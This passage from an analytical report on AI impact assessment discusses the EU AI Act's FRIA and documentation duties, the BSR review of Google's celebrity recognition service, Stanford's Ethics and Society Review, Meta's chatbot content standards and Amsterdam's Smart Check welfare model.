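Article 27 also requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a vendor's guide written before the postponement, criticised the office for not having published one. Organisations can start without the template by using an existing method, such as the IAMA.

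### What developers must write down earlier

The Act's duties for providers begin during development. Under Article 10, a provider that trains a high-risk system on data must record where the data came from and, if they are personal, why they were originally collected. It must also examine the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and state its assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

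This requirement is closer to the oracle question than anything in Canada's questionnaire, the IAMA or HUDERIA. The developer of the care-management score would have had to write something like "we assume that spending on a patient measures their need for care". A specialist in health inequality would have rejected that assumption. But Article 10 does not require the developer to show it to such a specialist, nor does it specify how to test it, so a developer who saw no problem with cost data could write it down and continue building the system.

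The technical documentation goes further. The provider must complete it before selling the system or putting it into service. It covers the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. It also covers what the system is designed to optimise, how the developer labelled the training data, and what trade-offs the developer made. The 2026 amendments simplified the documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendments kept the Act's core requirements.

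A similar duty already applies to general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model has had to document what the model is designed to optimise and give the AI Office that documentation on request. For an update like the one to GPT-4o, a regulator could ask whether users' approval was part of the objective. But the regulator would have to know to ask, and OpenAI withdrew that update within days.

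Documentation has a weakness as a check on objectives, because a provider can write most of it after making the choices it describes. It only has to be ready by the time the system is sold, so a team may finish its model and then write a justification for the target variable it happened to use. CarCorp's staff, who moved from one convenient target to the next, could have given a reasonable explanation for each step afterwards. For most of the listed uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, and no outside inspector reads the documentation before the system reaches the market.

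### Does the European assessment come too late?

The table compares when each set of rules makes an organisation act.

| Moment | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Department consults its lawyers | The AI Act imposes no duty to justify the project |
| Design and development | Department explains its reasons, alternatives and data | Provider states its assumptions about the data and manages risks |
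| Before sale | No separate duty | Provider completes the technical documentation |
| Before first use | Department repeats and publishes its assessment, with peer review and approval at higher levels | Certain deployers complete a FRIA and notify the authority |
| During use | Department reviews its answers on a schedule | Deployer updates the FRIA if circumstances change |

Critics of the EU's approach have a strong case when a public body buys a finished product. By the time it must complete the FRIA, it may have signed a contract, connected the software to its records and promised savings. Several studies of other kinds of assessment, reviewed in the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, found that assessments came after the main policy decisions. In one study of health impact assessments, some results never reached the decision-makers because the assessment was not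 finished in time. The review notes that few studies recorded when assessments took place, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

However, the law requires only that the FRIA be done before deployment, and does not say when it must start. An organisation that buys its software can start the FRIA at the scoping stage, before it chooses a product. A hospital that did so could decide not to buy a risk score at all. The law also allows an assessment to begin the week before launch, when most organisations would find it very hard to stop.

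Defenders of the Act reply that providers' duties, which apply earlier, fill the gap. This argument is most convincing when a public body builds its own system or commissions one to put into service under its own name. The body is then both provider and deployer, so the people who know the goal also have to write down what the system optimises and the assumptions about the data. They can compare that record with the goal before training a model.

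The reply is weaker for bought software, because it is the provider that knows the score predicts cost, while the hospital knows that it wants to help the sickest patients. The hospital receives instructions that describe the system's purpose and performance, but the Act does not entitle it to the full technical documentation. The hospital could complete an honest FRIA, with a list of patients and a plan for human oversight, without learning that the score's target differs from its own goal.

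Data-protection assessments may fill more of the gap. They are due before high-risk processing begins, and training a model on people's records is processing, so a developer may have to do one before training starts. The developer must describe a legitimate purpose and show that the processing is necessary and proportionate to it. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the developer must consult the data-protection authority, which can forbid the processing. Article 27 gives no authority an equivalent power. In the Dutch review, public bodies also completed these assessments more consistently than the IAMA.

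Under Article 27, a deployer that has already covered some of the required matters in a data-protection assessment can build on it, and the FRIA adds what is missing. This saves work, but both assessments can miss the same problem. Data-protection assessors judge whether the data are necessary for the stated purpose. If a developer says its purpose is to predict the cost of care, the cost records are necessary. The assessors would have to go beyond the usual privacy questions to object that cost is the wrong thing to predict.

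A public buyer can close much of this gap through its contract. Before choosing a product, it can require each supplier to disclose what the system optimises and what the supplier assumes the data measure, both of which the supplier must have written down anyway. The buyer can then give this information, with a one-sentence statement of its own goal, to someone who knows the subject. For the care-management score, the supplier would have disclosed that the system predicts total medical spending, and the hospital would have written that it wanted to find patients with complex health needs. A nurse could have seen the difference before the hospital bought the system.

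## Human-rights consultants at Google and an ethics panel at Stanford

Google and Stanford University each had people outside a project review it before it went ahead, though no law required them to. In 2019 Google hired a human-rights consultancy to assess a face-recognition service before its launch. In 2020 Stanford began withholding grants for AI research until a panel of academics had reviewed each project's risks to society. Both reviews appear to have changed some plans, but most of the evidence comes from the people who ran the reviews.

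### A service for finding celebrities in video

Film studios and broadcasters can search their huge archives of footage only if someone labels the footage, usually by hand. Google planned a service that would find famous faces in each frame by comparing them with a database of licensed images. The company commissioned BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, to assess how the service could affect human rights. The main published record is a four-page summary, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019).

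Google and BSR describe the timing slightly differently. Google writes in *Respecting rights* that it asked for the assessment before creating the tool. BSR's Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee (2019) write in *Google's Human Rights by Design* that the tool was already in development. Both accounts could be true if Google had a plan but no product. Either way, Google could still change whom the service would recognise, in what footage, and for which customers.

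BSR's stated objectives were to identify and rank the effects on human rights, recommend ways to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, encourage dialogue with those affected, and improve Google's handling of human rights. Considering whether to offer the service at all was apparently not part of BSR's task.

### How BSR assesses a product

Lindsey Andersen of BSR explained the general method at an engineering symposium, recorded in the National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It follows the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and has four steps:

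1. Identify the risks. Assessors start from a list of 31 rights, which includes privacy and a fair trial but also rest and leisure. They narrow it down through background research and interviews with the product team, outside experts and affected people.
2. Judge how severe each harm would be. They rate its scale, scope and reversibility, as in HUDERIA, each on three levels.
3. Prioritise the harms by severity and likelihood.
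4. Decide on action. This depends on how closely the company is connected to the harm (attribution) and how much it can influence the outcome (leverage).

The fourth step matters a great deal for a company that sells tools to other companies. Google chooses whose faces go into the database, so it can remove a child's face itself. But if a broadcaster uses the results to mock an actor, the broadcaster does the harm, and Google can influence the broadcaster only through its contract or by refusing to sell it the tool.

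The three-level ratings depend on judgement. BSR rates scope as small if a harm affects a minority of the "relevant population". A harm to child actors therefore has a small scope if that population is everyone in a celebrity database, but may have a large scope if the population is child actors, because it may affect all of them. When several groups at the symposium practised assessing an imaginary AI tool for journalists covering COVID-19, one thought a remedy would rarely be possible for people harmed by false health information, while another thought it might be. Betsy Popken, a human-rights specialist who ran the session with Andersen, acknowledged that such assessments may miss some risks, are more qualitative than quantitative, and do not replace technical tests.

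### Who counts as a celebrity

In Google's case, BSR considered privacy, freedom of expression, security, children's rights, non-discrimination and access to culture. Its first difficulty was that the media industry has no agreed definition of a celebrity. A loose definition could include children, or someone who appeared in the news once. Choosing a definition was part of setting the objective, because it determined whom Google would build the system to recognise.

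The next difficulty was consent, which BSR treats as informed only if people can take part in the decision and understand the risks and their rights. In the media industry, several parties may have to give consent or may hold the records of it, so it can be hard to establish what a performer agreed to. Licensing the images does not settle this, because a licence usually comes from whoever owns the photograph, and an actor who posed for a publicity picture has not necessarily agreed to become searchable by face.

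BSR also argued that famous people can be vulnerable, which a product team might not expect. They face harassment and hate speech on a much larger scale than most people, especially if their religion, sexuality or politics also makes them a target. Someone could use labelled footage to make misleading videos of them. Governments might ask a broadcaster to block footage of politically active performers, or to reveal where a performer had been. The risk also depends on what is being searched, and is lower for feature films than for news reports or security-camera recordings.

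Google product managers Barnes and Schwartz (2019) announced the service and described its safeguards on 30 October 2019 in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*. The table compares BSR's main recommendations with what the two organisations reported.

| BSR's recommendation | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Restrict the footage that customers may search | Its terms allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use |
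| Define "celebrity" narrowly, as someone who deliberately sought a public role | The service recognises a fixed list of actors and athletes, and customers cannot add anyone |
| Let celebrities opt out | They can ask for removal using a form |
| Screen customers | Staff review each applicant's business and intended use |
| Keep discussing real uses and misuse with customers, and train them | Neither organisation reported a response |

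Google adopted the four recommendations that it could carry out before making a sale. The remaining recommendation, which has no reported response, concerns what happens after a sale, when the risk is harder to control. BSR warned that Google had little insight into how customers used the service and would struggle to tell whether they were keeping to the terms.

Google's treatment of consent was also weaker than BSR's principle. People who act for a living have chosen to be seen, but that does not mean they have agreed to face recognition, and they can opt out only if they know the service exists. Child actors could also fit the definition, although Andersen points out that children cannot consent on their own. Barnes and Schwartz mention no minimum age, but they say there were other criteria they did not list.

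### What BSR could and could not establish

Google paid for the assessment, and BSR kept editorial control of the text. That control protects the wording of the findings more than the choice of questions, which the client helps to make. A consultancy that wants more work from technology companies also has some reason to favor changing a product over opposing it. Nothing published suggests that BSR softened its conclusions, but outsiders can read only the summary.

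BSR says its method includes consulting people who might be affected and independent experts, but its summary names none of them, so readers cannot tell whether it spoke to any actors or athletes. Performers often deal with studios through agents, so an assessor may find it easier to interview the agents, who could welcome publicity that their clients would rather avoid. BSR noted that some people in the industry have much more power than others, which is a good reason to hear from the performers directly.

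The assessment did not cover data on the system's performance, which Google reviewed separately. BSR warned that such products might recognise people of some races more accurately than others, but it could not check whether Google's product did. Human-rights specialists can identify which groups to test and engineers can run the tests, but they need to see each other's work.

BSR concluded that the collaboration had produced a service with a "lower human rights risk profile", and Allison-Hope and colleagues called the profile "significantly lower". No published measurement supports either description. The restrictions surely made some harms less likely, but Google might have introduced several of these restrictions anyway. According to Google's account of its review process, its own reviewers decide whether to pursue an AI application, or senior executives do if several products are affected.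 The reviewers consult outsiders such as human-rights experts if necessary, so BSR could influence the decision but not make it.

Google Cloud lists the image version of the service as deprecated in September 2024 and shut down a year later. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* lists the same dates for the video version. Neither page gives a reason, so the closure is not evidence that BSR's concerns were right or that the restrictions made the service unprofitable.

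### How Stanford tied ethics to research money

American universities have long had institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A team that trains a model on existing data may have no participants, so its work can go without ethical review even if the model could later harm millions of people.

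Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) was meant to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, when it reviewed projects seeking money from one of the university's AI institutes. They chose funding as the point of control because most AI researchers need a grant, whereas only those who already care about ethics attend voluntary advice sessions. The review works as follows:

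1. The researchers submit a statement with their grant application, usually a page or more. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design applies them.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the rating.
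4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that cause most concern, then decides which can go ahead and which need a reply from the researchers.
5. The panel's chairs discuss the reply with the researchers and panel members, sometimes more than once, and send the funding programme a recommendation. The programme makes the final decision and releases the money.

The organisers added the requirement for principles and design choices after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. Because researchers must name a design choice, they can't just reassure the panel that a risk is unlikely.

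The panel's members came from anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology, which gave it a wider range of knowledge than most project teams have. None came from a law department, however, and the panel did not work through a set of legal rights as BSR does. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out community representatives was an obvious limitation.

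### What the Stanford panel asked for

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project, though at least one panel member had wanted to veto several. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. This is probably the best evidence that outsiders added something, because it comes from comparing documents rather than from people's opinions.

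In one of the large projects, six academics from computer science, education and psychology planned to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged over the long term might concentrate on those who were easiest to retain. Suppose an hour of help raises a confident student's chance of staying by 10 percentage points and a struggling student's by 4. With 100 hours to give, one per student, the tutor would keep ten more students on the course by helping only confident students, but four more by helping only struggling ones. Rewarding the total number who stay would therefore favour the confident students.

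A purely statistical review could have approved this, because the tutor would put its time where it had the most effect, as the school in the earlier counselling example wanted. The panel objected that students from poorer families drop out more often, so the tutor could widen an existing inequality. Whether to keep the most students enrolled or help those who are worst off is a moral question, and the researchers had to face it before they built anything.

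The researchers replied that solving this problem was one of the project's research goals. They promised to consult experts in educational equality throughout, test the tutors with diverse groups of students, and design them for use with a teacher in the room. The panel accepted this. The promises were sensible, but the researchers had not yet chosen a different reward, so the panel had approved only a plan to look for one.

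Researchers on a project to detect stress at work made a weaker promise. They recognised that oppressive employers could use the technology to monitor staff, but said only that they would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, they explained how they would protect the data but did not address what might happen after a company commercialised the technology. The panel recommended funding after the researchers promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project, although an employer who bought a commercial version could ignore those papers.

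### What the survey answers show

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller projects, and 23 projects responded. Of the respondents, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, rising to 67% among those the panel had asked for a reply. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a reply would do it only if required, which supports making the review a condition of funding.

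The sample is small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. That interval does not account for differences between the researchers who answered and those who did not. If nobody on the twelve projects without responses had felt any influence, the overall share would be roughly 38%.

In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed because of the review, and two of those described the change as significant. An engineer said the team "might flip our whole research approach" to focus on privacy. Six more researchers expected the review to affect work that had barely begun. Five thought it had changed nothing, and one said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

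Self-reports can show that researchers found the process tolerable and remembered it as useful, which matters because a review that everyone resents will not last. They can't show that the research became safer, because researchers may credit the review with changes they would have made anyway, or may call a better-worded statement a change in design. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, that there was no comparison group, and that a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review.

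A stronger study would compare each project's design before and after the review, ideally using judges who did not know which version came first. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) comes closer to this by following papers across resubmissions after reviewers had flagged ethical concerns. According to the paper, earlier work on ethics review at AI conferences looked at single rounds and did not consider whether the reviews shaped the research. But conference reviewers see a project when it is nearly finished, so the results may not apply to a review like Stanford's.

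By November 2024, Stanford's panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. These figures come from a letter by Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the research, and the review's organisers. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening existing inequalities (60%). Excluding affected communities from design and use came up in 26%. The organisers had also given researchers a fuller template, with questions such as whose interests the project leaves out. Many researchers in the first year had asked for more guidance of this kind.

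In one case described in the letter, researchers planning a model to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realized from the template's examples that somebody could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than they had proposed. After consulting policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, the researchers decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help, which prompted work on a framework for preventing misuse in biomedicine. A framework on the same subject appeared that month in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Hadly, who wrote about it for Stanford HAI, it includes protocols for stopping work when the risks outweigh the benefits. The letter does not give the number of projects that changed their designs or the number that the panel opposed, which would be the most useful figures.

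### Should an ethics panel be able to refuse?

Most of the Stanford researchers interviewed, 11 in all, agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted rejection only after a serious attempt to solve the problem. Engineers were the most hesitant. One feared that funding would come to depend on a combined score for scientific merit and social good. Another argued that some research is worth doing because its results could cause harm, since someone will do it anyway and others need to understand it.

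These worries are reasonable for basic research, where nobody knows how others will use the results, but less serious for a system that an organisation intends to use on people. Bernstein and colleagues reply that Stanford researchers remain free to seek money elsewhere. This protects academic freedom, but it also lets a determined team avoid the panel. The reply would also fail if every funder adopted the same rule.

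A medical researcher questioned how much authority the Stanford panel deserved, since an IRB that approves a harmful experiment can expect serious trouble and the panel would face no comparable consequences. The organisers accept that the panel will make mistakes. They give the hypothetical example of it approving a health-care algorithm that turns out to be racially biased, citing the study of the cost score. Each proposal may have only two readers, and the organisers had not tested whether different readers would raise the same concerns.

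The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme linked ethics review to funding before Stanford did, reviewing the ethics of every proposal on its main list for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that staff pre-screened some of the proposals, and that two or more independent outside experts carried out the full screening. Using outside experts avoids a difficulty at Stanford, where panel members may have to criticise colleagues at their own university. Stanford deals with this by keeping the first comments anonymous and having the chairs handle the correspondence.

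### An ethicist's approval at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also had an ethicist approve its plans, but kept the whole process inside the company. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in an article that Global News reprinted as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and to produce false medical information or an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

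Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were erroneous and contradicted company policy, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and he acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised document. The Decoder later reported that Meta had changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance.

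Nobody outside Meta knows what the chief ethicist read, whether they objected to anything, or whether they could have refused. A reviewer could easily have missed the passages in a document of that length, or approved the general approach without checking every example. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of the standards and said he intended to learn who had approved them and how long they had been in effect. It would be unfair to blame one person on this evidence, but the case shows that an ethicist's name on a document does not mean anyone examined it carefully.

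The staff who approved the standards may also have been under commercial pressure. Current and former employees told Reuters, in a second report reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. An employee who objected to romantic role-play would have been opposing something that made the product more engaging.

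### Conditions for effective expert review

The three cases differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | BSR at Google | Stanford's panel | Approval at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before launch | Before funding | Unknown, but the rules guided training |
| Independence | Outside consultancy, paid by Google | Academics from the same university, outside the project | Employees |
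| Information | Access to the product team, but no performance data | A proposal and the researchers' replies | Unknown |
| Publication | Summary | Overall results and some cases | None until Reuters obtained the document |
| Power | Advice only | Could delay the money and recommend refusal | Unknown |

Early review helps, and would have helped the Stanford researcher who had already collected the data, but it is not enough. Meta's staff used the standards to build and train chatbots, so a reviewer's objection could have changed how the chatbots behaved. Stanford's panel also faced the Collingridge dilemma because it saw only plans, so its organisers wanted researchers to report each year on whether their projects had changed.

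BSR and Stanford's panel were each only partly independent. BSR depended on Google for its fee, and the panel's members depended on their colleagues' goodwill, but neither group had to make the product succeed. A company could make its consultants more independent by agreeing in advance on the fee and the full scope, including whether to build the product at all, and by promising to publish the findings whatever they are.

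The effect of outside scrutiny is clearest at Meta. Reuters sent its questions in early August, and by August 14 the company had removed the passages about children, which had passed its own approval process. Senator Edward Markey argued in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until the reporting exposed them. The threat of bad publicity must have contributed, so this doesn't prove that Reuters understood the problem better than Meta's staff. But publishing the rules earlier would have put the same pressure on Meta before its chatbots used them.

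The power to withhold money or approval matters most when following good advice would require a large sacrifice. BSR had no such power, but Google still adopted most of its main recommendations, which limited the service without threatening it. Robodebt's officials disregarded legal advice that would have eliminated most of their promised savings, and OpenAI kept working on its adult mode after its advisory council objected unanimously. Stanford's panel had more leverage because researchers could not spend the money until they had responded to it. But it recommended every project in its first year, so it is not yet known whether the funding programme would follow a recommendation to refuse.

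Three cases cannot show how much each condition contributes, particularly when the systems are so different. Research on company ethics boards does not show this either. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes the subject as understudied and finds only limited work on how to design one. An organisation could help by recording the experts' advice, its own response and its reasons for any refusal, then checking a year later whether it had kept its promises. BSR's summary is a good start on recording the advice and the response, but Google never published what it learned from its customers.

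## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a careful process and a disputed goal

From 2019 to 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city took more care than most organisations do. It completed several impact assessments, sought outside advice, consulted benefit recipients, tested the model for bias, and tried it on live applications before deciding whether to adopt it. The trial went badly, and the city abandoned the project. Some of the people involved think the process worked as intended. Others think the city should never have tried to build such a model, and a council representing benefit recipients had told the city this twenty months before the project ended.

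Most of the evidence comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports (a non-profit newsroom), MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters the model and its documentation, but data-protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Officials therefore ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back totals for each group. The technical results are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the main story is in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

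### What the city wanted to improve

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home, sometimes without warning, and the applicant may wait longer for money. In more than half of these investigations, they find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told reporters that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

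The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of them. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its caseworkers. Catching an error early can help the applicant, because people who receive too much usually have to pay it back. In one document the city predicted that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

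Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted an applicant's education, neighbourhood, gender and children as risk factors.

### The model and its labels

Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each applicant, including the value of their assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had applied for benefits before. The data also covered income and housing, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid proxies for ethnicity such as postcodes.

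The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a person's score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". City employees made that judgement and admitted that it was open to interpretation. An application could be investigation-worthy without being fraudulent, for example if the applicant had misread the form. The data also left out applicants whom no caseworker had suspected. If caseworkers were quick to suspect one group, the records would contain more of that group's mistakes. Investigators who judged the group harshly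 would also have recorded mistakes that nobody had made. The coeliac-disease model described earlier had a similar flaw, because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill.

Selecting the cases this way also distorted the scores. Lighthouse Reports found that more than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of new applications deserve investigation, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. For new applications, the odds are 1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93), or about 0.096, a probability of only 9%. On these assumptions, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation.

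The true figures are uncertain because the 7% measures how often caseworkers were suspicious, not how often they were right. But the calculation needs only the cut-off and two percentages that the city could have known before the pilot.

### The safeguards, in order

The city has not published dates for all of its checks, but the order was roughly this:

| When | What the city did | Result |
|---|---|---|
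| During development | Completed a data-protection assessment, an IAMA, another AI impact assessment and a security scan | Staff listed the risks and the measures to reduce them |
| During development | Consulted its data-protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte | All three approved |
| Autumn 2021 to March 2022 | Met the Participation Council three times | The council asked the city to stop, and the city removed some variables |
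| May 2022 | Tested the model for bias and compared it with caseworkers | The model was biased against migrants and men |
| After May 2022 | Reweighted the training data | The difference by nationality nearly disappeared |
| Early 2023 | Listed the model in the public register and informed the elected city council | Some councillors objected to hearing so late |
| Spring and summer 2023 | Ran a pilot on live applications | The model performed poorly and new biases appeared |
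| November 2023 | Heard a recommendation from Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser | He advised the city to stop, and it did |

De Zwart, a former director of the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally since about 2021. He told the reporters that the city had used everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit" and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea.

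### Measuring bias and correcting it

For the first bias test, analysts ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also had to decide what counted as bias. The figures that Lighthouse published for the original model show how much depends on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
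|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the second measure, and non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three. The city chose the third, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a defensible moral choice, but it rules out some others. The third measure is the first multiplied by the second (53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%). If the model flags one group more often than another, their false positive shares can be equal only if its flags are wrong more often for the group it flags less.

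The figures also imply that staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms are in a second language, or staff may have judged them more harshly. The labels cannot show which explanation is correct, because they come from the same staff.

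To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and staff judged 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applicants worth investigating. Giving each of those 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of those 40 a weight of 1.25 makes both groups count as 50. Reversing the weights for everyone else also gives 50 in each group. This removes the model's basis for associating nationality, or anything that goes with it, with being worth investigating.

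Reweighting worked on past applications. Before it, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Afterwards, the shares wrongly flagged were almost equal. In internal tests, the model also identified suspect applications 20% more accurately than caseworkers. But reweighting did not change any labels, so it could not correct a wrong judgement about a particular person.

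De Zwart warned that the method might help migrants on average while leaving migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. Lighthouse found that full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting by nationality increased the difference. The city had not checked for this, because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

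### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Sources give slightly different dates, all between March and September 2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who or what chose the cases | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
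| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias, and nobody has explained why. The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation hardly changed. Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was too low. Raising it would have been easy but might not have removed the bias.

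The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no figures. The reporters' conclusion about performance is better documented, but the comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. The Pulitzer Center story describes an employee reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had nothing to compare it with at the time.

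The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often than men, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. A pilot of this size can therefore produce a worrying result without settling whether the model discriminates. These counts are invented, so the real evidence may be stronger or weaker.

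Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city council agreed with his decision the following April. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the first figure is rough because existing staff did most of the work.

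The formal reason, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, was that the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. Hardly any system could meet that condition, and neither could caseworkers. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that completely preventing discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can only really establish it after it has happened. It would have been more useful for the city to decide before the pilot how large a difference between groups it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to measure that difference.

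### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council was an official advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021, and in March 2022, before the first bias test, it advised the city to stop. It gave three main reasons:

- The model discriminated, for example by treating a person's age as a sign of risk.
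- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate when, by the council's figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city dropped age and some other variables and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. Openresearch.amsterdam presents these changes as evidence that citizens played a crucial role. They were improvements, but they mainly addressed the first objection. Removing variables did not change how many applications were fraudulent, and the city still planned to score every applicant. It had received advice on whether to pursue the project but used it to decide how to build the model. After six months the council stopped taking part.

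De Koning doubts that any version would have satisfied the council, because he thinks its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but that doesn't make the members wrong, and other people are poor at guessing what benefit recipients will accept. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI than other people. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Smart Check only selected cases for people to examine, so recipients might have minded it less than an AI that made the decision.

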